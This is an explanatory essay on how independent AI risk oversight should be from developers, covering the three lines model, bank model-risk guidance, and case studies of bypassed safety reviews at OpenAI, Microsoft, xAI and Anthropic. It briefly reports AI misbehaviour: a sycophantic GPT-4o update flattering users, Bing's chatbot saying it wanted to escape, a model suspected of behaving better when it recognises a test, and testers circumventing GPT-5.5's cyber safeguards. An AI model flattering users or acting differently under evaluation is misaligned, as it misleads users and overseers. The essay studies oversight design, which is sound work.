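# How independent AI risk oversight should be from the teams that build the models: firewalls and structured interaction

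## What an AI risk oversight function does, and what independence means

An AI risk oversight function is the group of people in a company who judge how dangerous its AI models are but do not build them. The group may be a risk team, a review board or an internal audit department. The developers are the teams that train, tune and ship a model, and the managers whose own success depends on its progress. Developers know the model best, but they also want to finish it, and if they alone decide whether it is safe, they are judging their own work. Overseers who are independent of the developers have less reason to be lenient. They may also know less about the model, and if they have too little contact with the developers, they may learn of a problem only after the launch.

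Overseers work through controls, which are compulsory steps meant to prevent harm, such as tests, approvals or limits on use. A bypass is any case where work goes ahead without the control taking effect, whether someone dodges it on purpose or forgets it. How independent overseers should be from developers depends first on what the overseers have to decide, and when.

### From training to release

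When a company develops a new language model, a system that writes text and computer code, its developers choose the data, computing power and target abilities before the main training run. Overseers involved at this stage can ask what dangerous abilities the model might acquire, agree on tests for intermediate versions, and decide which results would halt the run. Setting these thresholds in advance matters because they look more negotiable once the company has paid for most of the training.

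When a training run finishes, the company has a model that nobody outside has seen, and employees will want to use it at once to write code or run experiments. The decision to allow internal use is easy to overlook because no customer is waiting, but a model with access to the company's code and passwords can do damage long before launch. The overseers therefore have to decide who may use the model, what it may access and who monitors it.

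Before release, developers usually train the model further on narrower material and add safeguards such as filters on dangerous requests. The overseers review the developers' test results, run or commission their own tests, and conclude that the model should be released, released with limits, worked on further, or not released. A release gate is a point at which work must stop until a named person or body gives approval. Despite the name, a company can also put one before training or internal use. In some companies the overseers have the power to give or refuse approval. In others they only advise, and an executive can issue an override, which is a recorded decision to proceed against their advice.

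Oversight continues after release. A software update, a new tool or a new group of users can change what the model can do and whom it can affect, so someone has to decide which changes require another release review.

### The three lines model

Many industries divide this kind of work using the three lines model, which separates the people who own a risk, the specialists who advise and challenge them, and the internal auditors who check both. Most writing since 2020 uses the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published that year. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out which teams in an AI company would belong in each line.

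| Line | Teams in an AI company | Their work | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads, product managers and the executives above them | Build the model and manage its risks from day to day | None: they own the risk |
| Second | Risk management under a chief risk officer; legal and compliance staff | Supply expertise, monitor and challenge the first line | Some distance from the first line, but still part of management |
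| Third | Internal audit, perhaps with an independent ethics board | Check whether the first two lines' work is effective | Independent of management, and so of both other lines |

The strict requirement applies to the third line. In the IIA's version, the board of directors hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets the head of audit without management present. Auditors also decline to give assurance on any activity they run or recently ran. Schuett explains that a board needs such people because its outside directors work part-time and depend on the executives they supervise for information about the company.

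The rules are looser for the second line. The IIA allows a company to combine it with the first, though the Chartered IIA's *Explained: The new Three Lines Model* notes that financial regulators require a clear split. A company can also have its chief risk officer report directly to the board. Even then, according to the IIA, second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge are part of how management makes decisions. A risk team that helps design a model's safeguards every week is part of that process, regardless of its formal reporting line.

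On July 8, 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement that keeps the three lines. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, Mims (2026) summarises the second line as supporting the first while staying separate enough to spot patterns and emerging risks. The risk commentator Norman Marks objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* that the new definition of the second line takes in half the company, because it covers anyone who offers expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Information security staff, for example, run controls and advise others on theirs.

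The same confusion arises at AI companies. A safety research team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is building part of the product. If that team then certifies that the model refuses reliably, it is reviewing its own work. Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams could take on second-line duties but rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. On the whole, he advised against giving them those duties.

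There is better evidence that the model is popular than that it is useful. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of whom reported that their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covered only internal audit, and some of it was weak. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. In 2022 he also found no public evidence that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the model. It is a sensible way to assign duties, but a company that adopts it still has to find out whether it works there.

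### Five parts of independence

It helps to divide an oversight function's independence from management into five properties, because a company can grant some and withhold others.

Independence starts with the reporting line, because whoever receives a finding can shelve it. If the overseers report to the head of research, their warnings about a new model go to someone who has promised to release it.

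The people who receive a risk team's reports may not be the ones who decide its pay and promotions. A chief risk officer may address the board every quarter while the chief executive sets her bonus and decides whether her deputy gets the next senior post. Staff will notice this even if nobody threatens them.

Independence also depends on how overseers get their information. They can gather their own evidence if they query the model, read the training logs and question engineers directly, rather than waiting for a slide deck. Schuett cites a criticism from earlier research on the three lines model that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. This dependence is hard for them to detect because a curated selection can look complete.

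A team may have all the evidence and still lack independent judgement, reaching the conclusion somebody else wanted. *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes banks where managers respond to an unwelcome result by pressing the model risk team until the result looks more palatable. A team can lose its independence this way within a few meetings, even if it has its own office and budget.

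The fifth part is the freedom to speak to a regulator or the public without permission from the people being criticised. The IIA bases independence on accountability to the board, unrestricted access and freedom from interference, all of which operate within the organisation. If the board itself wants to go ahead, an overseer with only those protections has no one else to take an objection to.

Suppose a company's chief risk officer reports to a board committee, which also sets her pay, but her staff have no access to the model and take their test results from the developers. She has the first two parts and lacks the third, so the board receives a frank report that relies on the developers' view of the model. Another company might put its risk analysts inside the research division and give them access to every log, but have them report to a manager who needs the launch to succeed. Those analysts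 would probably find more, but have more trouble getting anyone to act on it.

### Firewalls, structured interaction and capture

A firewall, in the organisational sense, is a barrier that keeps people, information or incentives apart. A rule that bars developers from seeing the questions in a safety test is a firewall around information, and a rule that bars people from reviewing a model whose launch affects their bonus is a firewall around incentives. One has to ask what each barrier blocks and in which direction, because a barrier that stops test questions from reaching the developers can still let training logs reach the overseers.

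Structured interaction is planned contact between overseers and developers under fixed rules on access, timing, records and who decides. A weekly review would qualify if the developers must present all new test results, the overseers may request any log, someone keeps minutes, and the head of risk alone signs the conclusion. An engineer might also mention a strange result to an overseer over coffee. Such unstructured contact may be just as informative, but nobody can count on it to happen, and it leaves no record if the overseer doesn't follow up.

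Independence is compatible with regular contact. Overseers can sit among the developers and attend their meetings while reporting to the board, drawing their pay from a budget the developers don't control and keeping their test questions secret. A risk team that works in a separate building and meets nobody, but reports to the head of research, lacks those protections despite its distance. The IIA took the same view of auditors in 2020, when it wrote that "independence does not imply isolation" and called for regular interaction with management. Its *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) repeats the point and cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to audit's independence from sharing responsibilities with the second line. The respondents were judging arrangements like their own, so the figure is better evidence of their comfort with sharing responsibilities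 than of audit's independence.

Their comfort could even be a symptom of capture, in which overseers come to share the interests or outlook of the people they oversee. Schuett reports the standard criticism of the second line, that staff who work too closely with profit-seekers take on their appetite for risk, and also cites research suggesting that internal auditors sometimes team up with the management they should be monitoring. A firewall around pay can remove a shared interest, but it does much less to stop overseers from absorbing the outlook of colleagues they like and admire.

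### Effective challenge

Bank regulators in the United States have a more direct test of whether oversight is any good. Banks use quantitative models to price loans and estimate losses, and a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

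*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), in the version the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) published for the banks it supervises, explains each element. Incentives improve when reviewers are separate from development, have no stake in the verdict, and are paid for the quality of their criticism. The regulators warned against relying on a model's users to criticise it, since users seldom question an output that favours them. Competence means technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Reviewers should treat the developer as an important source of information but never the only one. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management. A bank can demonstrate it with cases in which a review changed a model or its use.

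In this scheme, separation mainly supports the first element. Even a completely separate team can lack expertise, or have it and still be ignored. The regulators wrote that independence "is not an end in itself" and that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. They allowed developers to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work.

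On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing to effect change. The agencies play down structure more than before, and hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisation chart. They also allow a model to be used before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, with tighter limits or closer monitoring in the meantime. This exception could make validation easier to bypass, because developers under deadline can nearly always describe their need as urgent.

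Neither document binds an AI company. The 2026 guidance is unenforceable even against banks, and it expressly excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. An AI company that borrows the idea of effective challenge also has to account for who bears the harm. The regulators reasoned in 2011 that the bank as a whole ultimately bears its model risk, which gives its senior managers their own reason to want bad news early. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company, so overseers there cannot assume that senior managers will support them, and their influence partly depends on that support.

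## Finding the ways a control can be bypassed

One way to find out how work could bypass an oversight function is to follow a model from training to release and ask, at each gate, how the developers could carry on if the control failed. Six kinds of bypass have occurred at AI companies so far. Developers never submit the work, or they submit it too late for anyone to test. The overseers see only part of the evidence, or they object and an executive overrules them. In other cases, the overseers tone down their own findings, or the company rewrites the rule before it applies to anything.

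Most of the public cases come from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals, because few AI companies have had so much of their internal business become public. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. In 2026, several insiders testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an early funder who now runs the rival company xAI.

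### Work that nobody submits

A review board can only review what reaches it. In 2021, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with it. Microsoft says that the companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and that they put GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, through this process.

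In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. The Indian news outlet Madhyamam adds that the test ran on Bing and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, based on "earlier models". Spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the Indian tests did not involve GPT-4, but Microsoft afterwards confirmed that they did.

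There were public signs of trouble well before the confirmation. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have met similar behaviour months earlier. An overseer with a list of every approved model and where each was running could have checked those users' complaints against the list. The early sign of this kind of bypass is a model, or a change to one, in use somewhere without a matching approval on file.

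At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A system prompt gives a model standing instructions before a conversation starts, so even a few new words in it can affect every answer. Grok began to produce theories about "white genocide" in South Africa (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025). In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI acknowledged that its code review for such changes "was circumvented in this incident". It promised to publish Grok's prompts and add checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

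xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted, so whatever it did after the first failure had not prevented the second. Members of Congress wanted to know whether the new promises had come to anything. In July 2025, in the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), they asked which of the additional checks the company had actually put in place. An overseer should ask the same thing after any such incident, preferably before the next one.

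Developers can also skip a review by telling colleagues that the work is exempt. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes such a case, based on sworn testimony heard in court in May 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. When asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

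Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, though The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported it only as something he hoped to prove. The court dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. His case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right. She now runs a competing company, which is a reason for some caution, but she was also one of the few people in a position to know. If exemptions were valid only when the person granting them put them in writing and copied in the safety board, nobody would have to rely on either person's memory.

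### Review that starts too late

Overseers may receive a model but have too little time to evaluate it usefully. OpenAI gave its preparedness team, which tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons, about a week to evaluate GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024. The Sun Journal carried a report that staff had complained about the compressed schedule, and The Decoder also reported the one-week figure. An OpenAI representative replied that the team had the full support of top executives, which doesn't address whether it had enough time.

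An executive who thinks a model's dangers are exaggerated can shorten the test plan openly and give her reasons. If she keeps the plan but allows less time for it, nobody can tell afterwards which tests suffered. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's executives might take this view of current models, and recalled that in 2019 the company had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Two students matched GPT-2's performance within months, and by 2024 it looked weak. If GPT-4o was equally harmless, a week of testing may have been enough.

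Such schedules may have become normal. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that safety testing at OpenAI had shrunk from months to days. A company can catch this drift early by recording how many working days its overseers had with each model before launch. It should worry if that number keeps falling while the models grow more capable, or if someone announces a launch date before there is a test plan.

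Even a long testing period won't help if the developers change the model or its safeguards at the end of it. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. The model was very good at cyberattacks, and OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from using it for them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI then said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

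OpenAI answered that other outside testers had tried the launch version and that it blocked every serious attempt they had verified. This is real evidence, and Transformer accepted that the safeguards might well be sound. But it objected that OpenAI had commissioned the check itself, so the public had to take the company's word for the result. The GPT-5.5 case is also one in which overseers lacked information, because AISI had no evidence about the version that people would actually use. An early sign of this problem, and an easy one to look for, is that the version on the test report differs from the version about to ship.

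### Overseers who see only part of the evidence

Schuett's warning about risk staff who see only what the developers show them also applies to a board of directors. Until November 2023, OpenAI's business answered to a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors. The structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. By the end, according to her testimony in The Mendocino Voice, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

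The board lacked some basic information. Helen Toner, another director, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. In the winter of 2022, by Hagey's account, Altman told the board that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later discovered that it had approved only one. The directors could have caught this at once by asking for the approval records, a much smaller request than asking to test the model themselves.

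The board was just as poorly informed about the Indian test, and learned only by chance that a model it was supposed to oversee was in public use. Madhyamam reports that McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, described the episode as "kind of completely ignored". It is less clear who was hiding what. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time, so Altman may have learned of it late himself.

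OpenAI's new board rejected the two former directors' account. A law firm hired by the board interviewed those involved, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and concluded that no safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. This seriously weakens the claim that he lost his job over a dangerous product. It does less to answer the complaint about how well the directors were informed, since they can be badly informed about a product that turns out to be safe.

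Executives can withhold information from overseers without lying. Toner said that Altman could always find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each problem she and her colleagues raised. Any one of those explanations may have been reasonable, but overseers who hear only from one executive can't tell whether it was. If they keep learning important facts from newspapers, users or a chat after the meeting, they should take it as an early sign that those facts aren't reaching them through the official channel.

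A contract between companies can have the same effect. In June 2023 the Lokmat Times relayed a Wall Street Journal report that only a few teams at Microsoft could see the inner workings of OpenAI's models, including the code and the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). OpenAI has good commercial reasons to restrict access, but a risk reviewer on any other Microsoft team would have had to judge a product without being able to inspect its main component.

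### Objections that management overrules

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company was adjusting the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch.

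The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users trying a new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers had to decide whether to hold the update back because of that impression alone. They launched it, and OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call".

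The numbers that outweighed the testers' concerns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* stresses that OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. The developers had also begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which OpenAI suspects made the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests counted those same ratings among users' reactions. The company had therefore trained the model partly to win approval and then treated that approval as evidence that the model was fine. The testers' vague unease was the only warning that did not depend on users' approval.

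The testers who had doubts had no power to act on them. OpenAI's tests could block a launch mainly over harm by malicious users, while results on problems such as deception were used more to track progress. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour as a possible reason to stop a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say who could invoke the new rule, which a tester with the same doubts would need to know.

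Sometimes the team that built the model is the one urging caution. According to the Wall Street Journal report in the Lokmat Times, OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing, and Microsoft went ahead. Fortune describes both companies racing to reassure the public about the chatbot's behaviour within weeks of the launch. OpenAI knew the model best because it had built it, but Microsoft owned the product and made the decision. If OpenAI also advised against the Indian test, that test is an example of both disregarded advice and work that nobody submitted.

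Overruling an objection bypasses oversight when the executive never addresses the objection itself. Executives are sometimes right to overrule, since overseers make mistakes and a company can't stop a launch for every doubt. A good early sign of a bypass is the lack of a written answer. Another is an unequal burden of proof, where a tester needs figures to delay a launch but the developers can go ahead without testing for the problem she raised. A risk team can count the objections, written replies and recorded overrides from the past year's launches. If there were many objections but no recorded overrides, people are probably overruling the team without admitting it.

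### Overseers who soften their own judgement

This route is the hardest to document because the final report contains no disagreement. The bank managers in the Risk.net article had to press their reviewers to get a more palatable result. In an AI company, the reviewer may soften a result unprompted, because she knows the developers and the launch date and can guess how they would react to the word "unsafe".

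The sycophantic GPT-4o update may be an example. OpenAI describes its hands-on testers as "experienced model designers", so they belonged to the same profession as the people whose work they were testing. Some worried more about the model's tone and style than about anything they would have called a safety problem. They may have felt only slight unease, or someone may have had a stronger objection and put it politely. OpenAI's account doesn't establish which. The case fits both routes, because managers overruled the testers, and the testers may have made that easier by understating their concerns.

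Fear can weaken oversight, just as friendship can. In October 2026 OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers became a political issue. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the danger of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. At the end of the month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had written to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed.

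Koch works with AI whistleblowers and openly sides with them, and neither his article nor the letter shows that any overseer changed a finding. The dismissals matter because of their effect on the staff who remain. An analyst who believes that colleagues lost their jobs over a warning will choose her words with that in mind, even if she is wrong about why they left.

Executives can also remove a whole team. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve her group, the AGI Readiness Team. The team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, broadly AI as capable as people. OpenAI offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs in the company. Whatever the reason for a particular reorganisation, overseers who know that their team exists only as long as management finds it useful have a reason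 to be agreeable.

A company that wants to detect softened findings needs to keep early drafts. If a finding changes from "serious" to "moderate" between the first draft and the last, the file should contain new evidence that explains the change. Reviewers can also write down their verdicts separately before they meet the developers, so that any later change of mind is visible. The company should also examine a review team that has approved everything for a year. The models may all have been safe, but the team's standard may have slipped unnoticed.

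### Rules that change before they bind

A company can avoid an inconvenient rule without breaking it by changing the rule before it applies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic had defined the first few levels, and it committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The aim was to work out what the next level would require before getting close to it.

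In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete pointed out that the current policy, updated on May 14, still lacked the definition of ASL-4 promised in the 2023 version. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated. An October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as increasingly strict sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement that Anthropic define future standards in advance. The company later added that the policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this, but noted that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for early warning signs, which were still missing.

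This is a fairly mild case. Anthropic did apply the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, and the promise it dropped was to prepare for a later stage. If the change dates from October 2024, Anthropic made it about seven months before the launch, which makes it less likely that the aim was to let this one model through. But the main list of changes on its website did not mention the dropped promise, so readers had to find it in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page.

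Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to keep the company to its mission. This procedure is better than many companies have, but its weak point is that a chief executive who wants to launch a model can also propose changing the rules for launching it. The Trust's influence was also uncertain. It was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but when Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

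A company can also narrow a rule so that it no longer covers awkward cases. In 2025 OpenAI revised its policy for testing future models to focus on the "specific risks that matter most", and CyberScoop reported that the policy explicitly excluded abuses around persuasion. The policy covered a new deployment only if it had a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability that OpenAI's existing safeguards reports did not address. Less than a month after the revision, security researchers raised concerns about the safety testing of GPT-4.1.

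No company can test everything, so it is reasonable to concentrate scarce staff on the worst risks. But someone then has to judge whether a model could plausibly be dangerous before it is tested. If the developers make that judgement, they decide whether their own work gets reviewed, and the overseers may never see the model. The GPT-4.1 dispute therefore fits two bypass routes, narrowing the rule and not submitting work for review.

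AI companies must be free to correct their safety rules, which can be out of date within a year. To tell a correction from a bypass, an overseer can apply both the old rule and the new one to the next model due for release. If only the old rule would delay the launch, the people who want the launch should not be the ones to approve the change. A revision proposed shortly before such a launch is an early sign of a possible bypass.

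### Which remedy fits which route

The table gives the main remedy for each route, but some routes need a second. For example, overseers who join a project early enough to test the model may still lack the authority to move the launch date. More separation is the main remedy only for softened judgement, but it could still matter a lot because softened judgement is the hardest failure to see.

| Route | Cases | Main remedy |
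|---|---|---|
| Developers never submit the work | GPT-4 in India (perhaps also an overruled objection); the change to Grok's instructions | More authority: no model or change goes into use without a recorded approval |
| The work arrives too late to test | GPT-4o in 2024; GPT-5.5 (also partial information) | More contact: overseers join the planning before training and follow every later change |
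| Overseers get partial information | OpenAI's board before November 2023, including its late news of the Indian test | More contact: overseers question engineers directly and read the original records |
| Management overrules an objection | The sycophantic GPT-4o update (perhaps also softened judgement); GPT-4 in Bing | More authority: a launch stops until a named executive answers the objection in writing |
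| Overseers soften their judgement | Possibly the testers of the GPT-4o update; the pressure created by dismissals at OpenAI | More separation: developers have no say over the overseers' pay, promotion or dismissal |
| The company rewrites the rule before it binds | Anthropic's ASL-4 promise; OpenAI's narrower testing policy (with GPT-4.1, also work that nobody submits) | More authority: someone with no stake in the next launch can veto the change |

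## Weighing separation against contact

A company may need both more contact and more separation, but increasing one may reduce the other. An overseer who sits in on training meetings for six months will know the model far better than a stranger, but she will also know, and perhaps like, the people whose launch she may have to delay.

Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, describes the same difficulty in government. Officials have to make the effort to gather information, and then somebody has to use it well. Rules that improve one can harm the other, and he thinks legal scholars have mostly neglected the gathering. If one tool has to do both jobs, it will probably do neither perfectly, and a job the designers ignore may go "very badly indeed". The arguments for separation and for contact can both be right, because the first is mainly about whether overseers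 will honestly report what they know and the second is mainly about whether they will know anything worth reporting.

### The argument for separation

The argument for separation starts from the claim that overseers soften their findings when they depend on developers for pay, a future job, or just quick answers to their questions. They may not notice the effect, since people who have argued for one side in an experiment stay biased when they later try to act as judge. The best objection is that developers often want to hear bad news. An engineer who learns of a fault early in a project can fix it easily, though she may hate to hear of it the week before launch. Dependence may therefore do little harm for most of a project but a lot at the end.

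Softened findings matter only if they change decisions. An experienced executive might know that her risk team writes "moderate" when it means "serious", and adjust for it. But she can do this only if the team softens every finding by the same amount. If it writes "moderate" for both moderate and serious faults, she can't tell them apart.

Moving overseers away from developers makes them less dependent on developers for pay and friendship but more dependent on them for information, because the developers have to send them the model and explain the logs. Overseers and developers also compete for jobs in the same industry. A reviewer who hopes to build models at a rival company next year has a reason not to seem obstructive that no barrier inside her current company can remove.

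Finally, the gain in honesty from separation has to exceed the loss in knowledge. People who favour separation seldom state this premise, but their case depends on it, because an overseer who doesn't understand a model can be frank about it and still misjudge it.

### The argument for contact

Overseers who don't see the work miss faults or learn of them too late. Suppose a model keeps failing a safety test, and its developers decide in a meeting that some of the questions are badly written and drop them. The final report shows only a pass. An overseer at the meeting could have asked to see the dropped questions, but one who reads only the report has no reason to ask.

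Even with full access to records, an overseer needs somebody to tell her where to look, because a large project produces far more logs than a small team can read, and people don't usually log their hunches. There is still a strong argument for giving her records instead of a place in the room. A company can grant access without anyone becoming friends, and she could look for dropped questions herself by reading the logs and querying every version of the model.

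Supporters of contact also claim that developers avoid review by people they don't know. If a risk team is known only for slow replies and long forms, developers learn to describe their work so that it doesn't need review, whereas they might message an overseer they know when something looks odd. Critics could reply that developers avoid anyone who can stop a launch, whether they know them or not. A friendly overseer may hear so much only because she has never used any of it against them, and developers could stop messaging her after her first refusal. Compulsory approvals would also prevent many attempts to avoid review, though they can't make anyone volunteer a doubt.

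The argument for contact holds only if overseers learn more from it than they stop reporting because of it. The best objection is that they soften the findings that matter most. A team that has grown close to the developers may report nearly every minor fault but tone down the one that would delay the launch. Its reports could then look thorough and still fail when they were needed.

Since at least the early 1980s, economists have studied how people with different interests share information. Their models are about bosses, advisers and courts. The models simplify a great deal, but they are useful here because they show which assumption produces which result.

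### Reports between people who want different things

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on what he tells her. He can send any message without penalty, she cannot check it, and they want somewhat different actions. They found that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into bands and reports only which band the truth lies in.

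For example, suppose a model's danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. The overseers want restrictions that match the danger, and the developers want them one point lighter. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. The developers can then credibly send only two messages, "low" for a danger below 7 and "high" for anything above it. The overseers set restrictions at the middle of the reported band, which is 3.5 for "low" and 8.5 for "high". If the danger is exactly 7, the developers want restrictions of 6, which is equally far from 3.5 and 8.5, so they have no reason to move the dividing line.

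The overseers in this example know about the developers' bias and allow for it correctly, but they still can't tell a model with a danger of 6.5 from one with a danger of 0.5, because both get the label "low". Similarly, an experienced executive can correct for the average bias in softened findings but can't recover the detail they leave out.

If the two sides differed by only half a point, the developers could credibly use three bands. If they differed by 2.5 points or more, the developers' message would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike, provided both settle on the equilibrium with the most bands. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) covers the extreme case, in which the sender wants the same answer whatever the facts are, so his message is worthless.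 Overseers would likewise learn nothing from a safety claim by developers who would call any model safe.

An AI company has at least two such conversations, one in which developers report to overseers and another in which overseers report to executives or the board. Making the overseers more independent moves their interests closer to those of a board that wants the truth, and further from those of the developers. By Crawford and Sobel's logic, the board then learns more of what the overseers know, but the overseers learn less of what the developers know.

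Crawford and Sobel assume that the receiver cannot check the message. Of their assumptions, this one fits an AI company worst, because overseers can often run the AI model themselves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older type of model about verifiable evidence, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Test results are closer to this older type because they are easier to leave out than to fake, but a developer's private suspicion that the AI model behaves better when it recognises a test is closer to Crawford and Sobel's unverifiable message.

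Crawford and Sobel also assumed that the sender already knows the facts. In Pei (2015), *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, the sender chooses what to learn, and learning takes effort. She then reports everything she finds, because she has little reason to spend effort on details that she would only report vaguely. But information can still be lost earlier, when she chooses what to learn. Developers who would rather not know about a danger can leave out the test for it and then honestly report all their results. Overseers therefore need a say in which tests the developers run, which means talking to them before testing starts.

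### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Overseers should care whether developers like talking to them, even if they have the authority to refuse a launch. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since she would probably do worse by guessing.

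The subordinate therefore gets his way whenever he is informed and his superior isn't. If her chance of becoming informed is *E* and his is *e*, this happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, if a chief risk officer has the last word on every release but understands only one model in four, while the developers understand nine in ten, the developers effectively decide 0.75 × 0.9, or about two-thirds, of the releases.

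Aghion and Tirole argue that anything that makes a boss less likely to be informed, such as overload or an urgent deadline, gives control to the people below her. They also point out that company directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it, and that outside examiners usually have to accept a thesis they first see when it is complete. A risk team that first sees a model a week before launch is in the same position, even if it has strong written powers. This is probably the best theoretical argument for early contact.

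The same model suggests that subordinates may withhold information from overseers with strong powers. Suppose the subordinate knows something that would make the boss's investigation easier. He shares it only if he expects to gain from her being better informed, which depends on how much of his own benefit he would keep if she chose her favourite project. He tells her if that share is larger than *e*, his chance of becoming informed himself. If it is smaller, he keeps quiet and hopes she stays uninformed.

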